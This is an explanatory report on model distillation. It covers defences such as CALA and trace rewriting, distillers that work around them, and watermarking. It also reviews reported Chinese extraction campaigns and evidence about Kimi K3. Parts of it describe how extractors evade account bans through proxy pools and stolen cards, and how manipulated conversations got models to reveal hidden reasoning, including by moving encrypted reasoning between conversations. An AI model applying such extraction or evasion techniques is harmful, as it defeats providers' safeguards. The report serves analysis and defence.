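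Their alternative, CALA, builds the defence into the teacher before customers use it. It leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and adds a small module that adjusts the teacher's scores for the next token. During training, a stand-in student takes a temporary step that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's traces. The module learns to favour the tokens this worsened student would choose, while other parts of the training keep it close to the teacher's original choices. The provider can adjust the strength of the module's effect with a single number and doesn't need the stand-in student when serving customers. In one speed benchmark, the unprotected teacher took 25.8 seconds to answer a batch of prompts, CALA took 31.5 seconds, and antidistillation sampling took 89.2 seconds and used almost twice the memory.

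CALA also protected slightly better than antidistillation sampling. With each defence set so that the teacher solved about 80 per cent of the school word problems in GSM8K, a student of the CALA teacher solved 47.7 per cent and a student of the other teacher solved 50.8 per cent. In a blind check of 100 traces, Dao and colleagues judged 36 of 50 from CALA and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling to be strictly valid, a difference that could be chance. All 100 came from defended teachers, so the check doesn't show how many errors the defences introduced. Still, 33 of the 100 contained faulty reasoning, which would matter to a customer who reads the traces to check an answer.

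The strongest reported effect comes from rewriting the trace after the model has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to rewrite each trace, keeping the answer and meaning but making the text poor training material. They tested variations of the instruction on a set of stand-in students and kept those that most reduced the students' performance. Students trained on traces rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20 per cent on GSM8K. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, with the same teacher and one of the same students, training on unaltered traces gave about 57 per cent.

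Rewriting made the teacher more accurate, by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. That benefit depends on the rewriting model being much better than the teacher, which had 7 billion weights. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger one to correct it, and would risk adding errors as well as paying for a second model to process every response. Allouah and colleagues also tested rewriting and found that it can noticeably worsen the reasoning that customers read.

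### Students trained to work around a defence

Most tests of these defences assume that the distiller trains on all the text it receives and weights every example equally. A real distiller can examine the text before training. It can also keep the text indefinitely and try different training methods, while the provider can't alter what it has already sent and never sees how the students turn out. The provider therefore has to consider the best student that anyone could train from the text.

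Allouah and colleagues gave the distiller one simple advantage. Their adaptive student estimates how much each trace would help it on problems of the kind it wants to solve, then gives the useful traces more weight in training. It asks the provider nothing extra and rewrites nothing. In terms of the earlier formula, the student multiplies the weight of each text by e^(η·v(y)), where η sets how selective it is, and so trains on

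p_teacher(y) × e^((η−λ)·v(y))

If η equals λ, the two adjustments cancel. In the example of the clear and roundabout steps, the released model wrote the clear step 36 per cent of the time. Multiplying that step's weight by e, or about 2.7, restores its share of the training to 60 per cent, the same as without the defence. In practice the student can only estimate v, and it can't give weight to text that the provider never released, so it undoes only part of the defence's effect. The table gives results on GSM8K.

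| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that trains on everything equally | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | about 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | about 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | about 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |

Against a student that trained on everything equally, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by five points and the student's by 23. Against the adaptive student, it lowered both by about five points, and it also made the teacher take nearly three times as long to generate each answer. Product of experts needed less computation and did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's accuracy by seven points and the teacher's by about six. On MATH, both defences cut the ordinary student's score from 15 to 9 per cent, but the adaptive student recovered to about 13.

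One of the low-value traces shows why the student recovers so much. The teacher begins a problem about a spaceship whose speed halves as passengers board, then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. An ordinary student is trained as heavily on that trace as on a good solution, whereas an adaptive one gives it little weight. Discarding bad traces also helped, but much less than weighting traces by value.

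Adaptive distillers can also change which defence looks best. Dao and colleagues let a distiller discard the 20 per cent of traces that its own untrained model predicted least well. At the strongest setting, where both defended teachers scored about 65 per cent, this filtering raised the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6 per cent under CALA and from 38.6 to 41.3 under antidistillation sampling, so CALA went from the better defence to the worse. CALA kept its lead at the two mildest settings. The comparison comes from a single run, and the differences at the milder settings are only a few points.

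Ma and colleagues tested rewriting against two adaptive methods, paraphrasing the traces before training and giving more weight to their most informative steps. The student did worse with either method than with ordinary training. Rewriting therefore held up better than the other defences, but neither method discards or replaces bad traces. Trace inversion replaces every trace, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it is immune to any defence that alters the reasoning but leaves the answers correct, because it never uses the provider's reasoning.

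If a provider alters only the reasoning trace, a distiller can therefore ignore it and rebuild a cleaner one from the answer. To prevent that, the provider would have to corrupt the answers too, which customers would notice, and which raises the question of whether they should be told. The experiments so far are too small to estimate the loss for a large laboratory. The students have at most 8 billion weights, and most of the tests are in mathematics, where a distiller can easily check answers and discard wrong ones. Altered text might protect better in subjects where no program can check the answer, but customers would also find errors hardest to notice there.

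### Marking the text

Providers mark outputs to prove afterwards that a rival trained on them, not to prevent the training. The usual watermark is statistical. While the model writes, the provider's software slightly favours a secret set of tokens, too subtly for a reader to notice. Someone who knows the set can count how often those tokens appear in a long text and calculate whether chance could explain it. A student model trained on marked text might pick up the same preference. A fingerprint identifies a copy of the model itself, for example when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model in breach of its licence. A student trained only on a model's answers isn't a copy, so a provider worried about distillation needs a mark that passes to the student through training.

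Ma and colleagues compared four earlier marks with one of their own. Their mark is an arbitrary association between a trigger and a reply, which a model adds to one trace in ten by rewriting it. The provider tests a suspect model by giving it the trigger and checking for the reply. The table shows the results for a student with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, when the provider could ask five questions. A false alarm means the test flagged a model that had not trained on the marked text.

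| Mark | Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K | Students detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | | |
| Swapped synonyms | 88.8 | 94% | 76% |
| Hidden signal in the token probabilities | 69.0 | 1% | 2% |
| Favoured tokens | 71.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Messages planted in the text | 88.8 | 77% | 0% |
| Trigger and reply, added by rewriting | 91.0 | 100% | 0% |

Jiang recommends watermarks because they can offer protection without degrading the text. The two statistical marks in this comparison lowered the teacher's accuracy by 18 to 20 points, and neither was detected in the Llama student. Favoured tokens were detected in a small Qwen student in 88 per cent of tests with 20 questions. The teacher was also a Qwen model, so the mark may have carried over only because both models split text into tokens in much the same way.

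The trigger and reply worked far better. With a smaller Llama student, it took 20 questions instead of five to reach 99 per cent. Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of cleaning the mark out of the text before training, but it remained detectable each time and the student became worse at mathematics. The method puts a meaningless association in a tenth of the customer's traces, and the provider has to rewrite them.

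The paper describes false alarms as "essentially zero", which is a little too strong. Each rate comes from 100 trials, and even with no false alarms in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. With 20 questions per test, two of the 100 trials wrongly flagged Llama-3.1-8B. A provider could easily improve the test by asking far more questions and using several triggers.

Finding a provider's mark in a student model would show that the provider's text had reached the student, but the provider would still need its account records to show who had collected it. For their broad imitations of ChatGPT, Gudibande and colleagues used conversations that its users had posted online. A developer that collects text from the web could pick up a mark in the same way and honestly deny having distilled anything. The provider would also need access to the suspect model, which a rival might use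 only internally. A positive test comes too late to withdraw what the student has learned, so marking protects a provider only as far as the threat of exposure or a lawsuit deters rivals, and that threat would deter criminals very little.

The best mark so far also goes into the reasoning trace, which most providers no longer show. These providers would have to put it in the answers or the summaries instead, where customers are more likely to notice it. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a mark would survive if a distiller reconstructed the reasoning and trained on it.

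## Extraction campaigns reported by companies and governments

The experiments described so far used small student models and modest amounts of text. American AI companies say Chinese competitors are covertly distilling their models on a far larger scale. They base these claims mainly on server logs that outsiders can't inspect.

Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the first accusations, which were against DeepSeek, to January 2025. That month DeepSeek released R1, and the White House AI adviser David Sacks publicly accused the company of distillation. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had also seen signs of distillation, but neither Sacks nor OpenAI published any data.

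OpenAI sent a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to "free-ride" on its models, and linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that these employees wrote code to access American models. The same month, Google reported more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, but did not name the sender.

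On 23 February, Anthropic published the first counts by company, accusing DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of running extraction campaigns. The White House made a similar accusation in April. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which alleges that "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" took part. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the memo's finding that the entities responsible were mainly based in China. Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the memo may not be independent confirmation.

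The later reports are larger and more detailed. The table includes Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, as described in the think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), and the five campaigns counted in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. A dash means the public accounts give no figure.

| Report | Accused | Volume | Accounts | Main targets |
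|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 and February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | – | General capabilities |
| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | – | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies | Reasoning, grading answers |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | | Coding, tool use |
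| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Billions of tokens" in "millions" of exchanges | – | Reasoning, coding, writing, mathematics |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Reasoning traces, software engineering |
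| | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning traces |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | – | Reasoning traces |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day run | Reasoning traces, cyber skills |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions |
| OpenAI, 30 September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, others unknown | 16,000 requests, 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000, in a cluster of over 15,000 | Hidden reasoning |
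| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | DeepSeek, people linked to Moonshot, others | – | Action against thousands to tens of thousands a week | Hidden reasoning |

The rows can't simply be added up, because Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, and the other rows cover periods ranging from two days to three months. SCSP also warns that the figures are lower bounds that nobody has independently verified.

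The September figures for the five companies come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that growth may come from better detection, and some from a change in the type of work, because a model that writes software makes a separate request for each step and can use dozens of exchanges on one task.

Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown after the period Anthropic described in June. The 28.8 million exchanges reported then work out at about 640,000 a day. Even if the May-to-July total includes all of them, about 122 million remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day. This comparison assumes that Anthropic hadn't missed much of the earlier traffic.

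### Resellers, pooled accounts and bought conversations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer needs an intermediary. This is usually a proxy service, known in the trade as a "transfer station", which resells access to American models. Anthropic says these services open thousands of accounts under false identities, and pay with stolen cards or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned such accounts, others replaced them within hours.

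Other routes go through cloud companies and services that pass requests on to many models. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that developers shared premium subscriptions across teams to save money, so the earlier cost estimate for 16 million exchanges may be much too high.

A company can also obtain a model's answers without sending it any questions. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. Applications and routing services had recorded their customers' conversations and sold them. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that its purpose was to collect conversations.

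Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi, and showed them Claude's answers. It kept at least some of these exchanges and used them to extract reasoning for training. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes AI models, instead answered its customers with its own MiMo model, then replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data.

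These routes make account bans less effective. An ordinary person who uses Claude through a third-party application may not know that the operator will sell the conversation, and nothing in the request would reveal it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point about purchased logs. Stricter identity checks could reduce fraud, but they would not stop a legitimate customer from selling answers.

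### Evidence from server logs

A provider can see which account sent a request, the internet address it came from, how the customer paid and what the model replied. Anthropic says it used such data to trace DeepSeek's traffic to specific researchers, and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

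This is the right kind of evidence for identifying a customer, but Anthropic has published its conclusions, not the records. Shared proxies also make it harder to assign traffic to a company. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so counting by account would have attributed other companies' traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but doesn't explain how it divided the requests.

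The logs are stronger evidence that the use was automated. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night.

Repeated prompts can reveal what a customer wants. In February, Anthropic described prompts from DeepSeek, some of which had Claude grade answers against a rubric, while others had it write versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

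The best evidence of training comes from developers who used Claude for programming. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs, while Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments. This let Anthropic see part of the training process, which a provider has to infer when a developer only collects answers.

Anthropic's claims about Alibaba show how uncertain that inference can be. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to distill Claude into versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. But Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, before the exchanges that Anthropic counted in either June or September. Either the totals leave out earlier traffic, or Anthropic means later models in the 3.5 series.

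Logs also don't show how much the training helped. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can produce large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training data contains little about those subjects, which is the concern behind OpenAI's cyber study. Anthropic has not published its experiments in a form that others could check.

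At the 2,000 output tokens per exchange assumed earlier, 190 million exchanges would contain about 380 billion tokens. That equals about 2.6 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and would cost about $9.5 million at $25 per million tokens. The amount of training material is probably smaller, because Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected, and part of Moonshot's traffic was customer service.

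Zhipu's behaviour gives some evidence that safeguards on the serving interface work, though one provider's safeguards can divert a distiller to other models without stopping it. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distill the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

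### Chinese documents

Apart from the companies' own reports, the best evidence comes from Chinese developers' publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025 Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write, refine and score training material for smaller Qwen models.

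Unlike server logs, these papers describe what the developers trained. They make the general accusation more plausible, because some of the same organisations have openly done similar things on a small scale. But they don't show that Alibaba secretly distilled its largest models, and they don't confirm any of Anthropic's numbers. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for industry but don't instruct anyone to distill American models.

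### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The accusation appears in the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and the date comes from eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

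The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but the list for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The first version of V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those dozen models existed.

DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain the discrepancy. The table shows which alleged teachers were available when each version came out.

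| DeepSeek model | Released | Alleged teachers available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | No others |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | Also previews of Gemini 2.5 and, by a few days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Also Grok 4 and, by about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

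If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list for some version of it. But the dates would still conflict, because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after "mid-2025". R1's May update also came before the release of four of the alleged teachers. The agencies don't explain these discrepancies. They may have written "mid-2025" when they meant "late 2025", or merged evidence about different models into one list.

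The error matters most for the original R1, whose release did more than any other to start the dispute. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when R1 came out, and neither wrote the long reasoning traces that made R1 notable. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which isn't on the list. The advisory therefore gives little support to the claim that R1 got its reasoning from an American model, although the claim could still be true.

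Other entries look careless. The list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never used these names, which probably refer to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1. Moonshot's list counts one Google image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, so Moonshot could have downloaded it without a disguised account.

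The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. Scale alone can't show this, because a company can send millions of requests and still get most of its results from other work. The agencies may have supporting intelligence, but they have not published it.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have all accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of extraction. The most specific claim about a single model comes from the agencies, which say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* (2026) dates K3's release to 16 July. The five weeks between those dates are long enough for some fine-tuning but not much else.

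Anthropic's account doesn't obviously match this. It says only one distillation case in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it describes Zhipu's abandoned attempt on Fable. Most of the requests it says Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have drawn on information that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic would be well placed to confirm any use of its strongest public model by Moonshot.

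On 30 September, OpenAI published its own accusation, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It first noticed attempts to extract hidden reasoning in the first week of July. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. The operators manipulated conversations so that a model would reproduce reasoning it was supposed to keep hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. In one method, they moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got a model there to write it out.

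The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one actor was behind all of it. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also gave no success rate and, according to Tom's Hardware, did not say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

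The 16,000 requests at the peak came from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each. A distiller spreading requests thinly to avoid detection would produce that pattern, but so would many people trying a trick they had heard about. Panfilov and colleagues, the outside researchers who found related weaknesses, also ran tests in early July, so an extraction attempt in the logs did not necessarily come from a competitor.

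Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train K3. The July campaign could have contributed very little to K3, because it peaked eight days after K3's release. It might have helped train a later model, and Moonshot could have collected other material earlier. In July, Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

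### Interests behind the accusations

The companies that report distillation have commercial reasons to do so, because customers may hesitate to buy a cheaper Chinese model they believe is a copy. They also want government help. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news account of OpenAI's November post, reports that OpenAI has called for legislation from Congress and tighter export controls.

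In February, Anthropic argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress had misled people into thinking that export controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on American models. It added that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. Critics could use the same evidence to argue that the controls achieve less than their supporters hope, since Chinese companies can make up for scarce chips by collecting answers from American models.

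American officials were also negotiating with China during these months. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. The agencies published their advisory about two weeks before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. These circumstances gave officials a reason to state the accusations strongly, but that does not make them false.

Some of the companies' admissions are more credible because they go against the companies' own interests. Anthropic disclosed that Chinese laboratories had worked around its protections for hidden reasoning, and that it had answered more than 151 million requests from a company it was trying to exclude. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses that outsiders had found.

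OpenAI's enforcement figures from November are harder to interpret. Okdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for suspected distillation, and IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the numbers have risen markedly since the summer. The rise could mean more attempts, better detection or a lower threshold for action. One operator may control thousands of accounts, so the figures are a poor guide to how many distillers there are, or how much they obtained before OpenAI acted.

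### Denials and countercharges

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek said that the model had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model, like most, had trained on web text that would have included AI-generated answers. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips. Alibaba, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan did not respond when Reuters asked about their papers.

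The Chinese government rejected the American claims in September and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. Its officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

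The countercharge from China is that American companies distill Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If the report is right, Thinking Machines used the same technique, but it did not need false accounts because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware also raises a broader charge of hypocrisy, since OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves be accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles.

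The American complaint is therefore mainly about how Chinese companies obtained the answers and whether they had permission to train on them. Chinese developers seem unsure how ordinary use of a foreign model differs from organised collection of its answers for training. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the developers had asked Beijing's industry regulator to explain the difference.

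## Released models and how much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Outsiders cannot inspect the providers' server logs, but they can query a released model and look for signs of the models it was distilled from. Kimi K3 has drawn the most scrutiny. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and it scored close to the best American models on many tests. On 22 July, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3.

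Signs of Claude in K3 would show that Claude's text had reached K3's training data, but not how much worse K3 would have been without that text.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Soon after the announcement, people shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. Commenters on the forum Hacker News, a weak source, put the share at about 15 per cent. One added that K3 could give the exact identifier of Anthropic's current model, which Claude itself does not produce.

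In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, attributes the habit to fine-tuning, because a model trained to predict the next token picks up clusters of words that recur in its training text. He thinks this text was reasoning that developers extracted through the serving interface against the provider's wishes, since answers alone would be harder to train on and less likely to pass on the name.

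The name could also have reached K3 innocently, through conversations with Claude that users posted online. The identifier looks more like it came from a technical log than from a chat, but users publish logs too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found 6,708 working sessions of American models on two public sites. More oddly, if Moonshot relayed some Kimi requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, a screenshot from Kimi's own service might show Claude's output.

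*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a test published on the forum LessWrong, found that telling K3 it was Claude changed neither its style nor its behaviour. K3 ordinarily behaved like Claude on the test's safety questions, but so did the other Western frontier models. The researchers suggest that training merged any Claude material into K3's single default character.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim in July, saying American authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He gave no details and may have meant habits like these, which are much weaker evidence than a mark planted by a provider.

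### A few words of Claude's reasoning

The most careful comparison so far is in an appendix by Panfilov and colleagues, who had already recovered hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. For each question, they gave K3 the first one per cent of Opus's reasoning (about five tokens in their examples) as though K3 had written it. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

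One question was about the order of five short unstressed words in Old Russian. Opus's reasoning began "This is about Old Russian". Given that opening, K3 began its answer as Opus did, with a heading and a sentence about the strict order that the linguist Zaliznyak had established, whereas without it K3 began with the solution.

To measure the effect, Panfilov and colleagues counted how many of the single words, word pairs and word triples in the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer also appeared in K3's. They took the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts and averaged the results. They used Inkling, Thinking Machines' open-weight model, as a control. Each cell in the table gives the overlap without the borrowed words, then with them.

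| Model answering | Source of the opening words | Science and mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

K3's overlap with Opus rose on 29 of the 30 questions. None of the other three pairings showed a significant change after correction for multiple comparisons.

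At baseline, K3 resembled Opus less than Inkling did in both groups of subjects. Whatever K3 learned from Claude-like text therefore seems to stay latent until something elicits it, and telling K3 that it is Claude does not elicit it. Inkling is also an imperfect control. Its training data reportedly includes earlier Kimi output, which may explain why its answers already overlap so much with K3's and why K3 had little room to move towards Inkling.

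Panfilov and colleagues next asked how likely each model was to reproduce Opus's text word for word. If a model has a probability p of writing a particular run of 16 tokens, its chance of doing so at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Given only the question, K3 would need about ten billion attempts to reproduce a run of Opus's hidden reasoning, so it had not memorised that reasoning. Given all of Opus's reasoning, K3 would need about 100,000 attempts to reproduce a run of Opus's visible answer. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would need about ten million, and Inkling and DeepSeek's V4 Flash more than 100 trillion.

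A further experiment used 90 problems, mostly from programming contests, and began a model's reasoning with only the first four words of another model's. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two models' reasoning apart by patterns of letters, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Four words from Opus lowered the score for GLM-5.2 against Opus from 0.99 to 0.94, and for K3 against Opus from 0.99 to 0.97. The classifier could still almost always tell the Chinese models' reasoning from Claude's.

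Both models also reasoned more briefly after the four words, as Opus does. K3's median fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 and GLM-5.2's from 17,600 to 7,800. The four words contain no instruction about length, so the models must have associated the phrasing with short reasoning. But four words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, cut the medians to 3,500 and 10,100, more than two thirds of the reduction in each case.

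The results for OpenAI's model show how hard it is to tell where a resemblance comes from. Without any borrowed words, K3 already shared 12 of its 40 most characteristic phrases with GPT-5.6 Sol, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". Sol went on sale only a week before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained on it. The resemblance may come from older OpenAI models or from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose reasoning anyone can read.

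Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". Their reconstructions of the hidden reasoning are approximate, the problems are few, and outside companies ran the models in ways the researchers could not control. But text on the public web does not fully explain the results, because every developer can collect it, and only K3 and GLM-5.2 drifted clearly towards Opus, while DeepSeek's and Thinking Machines' models did not. The other developers may have collected less of this text or collected it earlier, and K3, as the largest of these models, may be better at picking up on a hint. On balance, the evidence favours the view that Moonshot and Zhipu trained on a good deal of Claude's output, by whatever route it reached them.

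Tests designed to detect whether one model was distilled from another have so far been tried only on a small scale. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some copies of a 3-billion-weight model on a teacher's reasoning and others on reference answers alone. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared it with both groups. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. Doing this for K3 would mean training several models of similar size and recipe, which nobody outside Moonshot could do. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) offers a less demanding method, but it needs an earlier version of the suspect, which the developer may never have released.

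A lack of visible signs is also weak evidence that no distillation took place. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research that tries to keep providers from detecting distillation.

### How far behind the rivals are

If distillation lets rivals copy a frontier model quickly, they should trail the frontier closely. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests on one scale. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the score that best predicts its results. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

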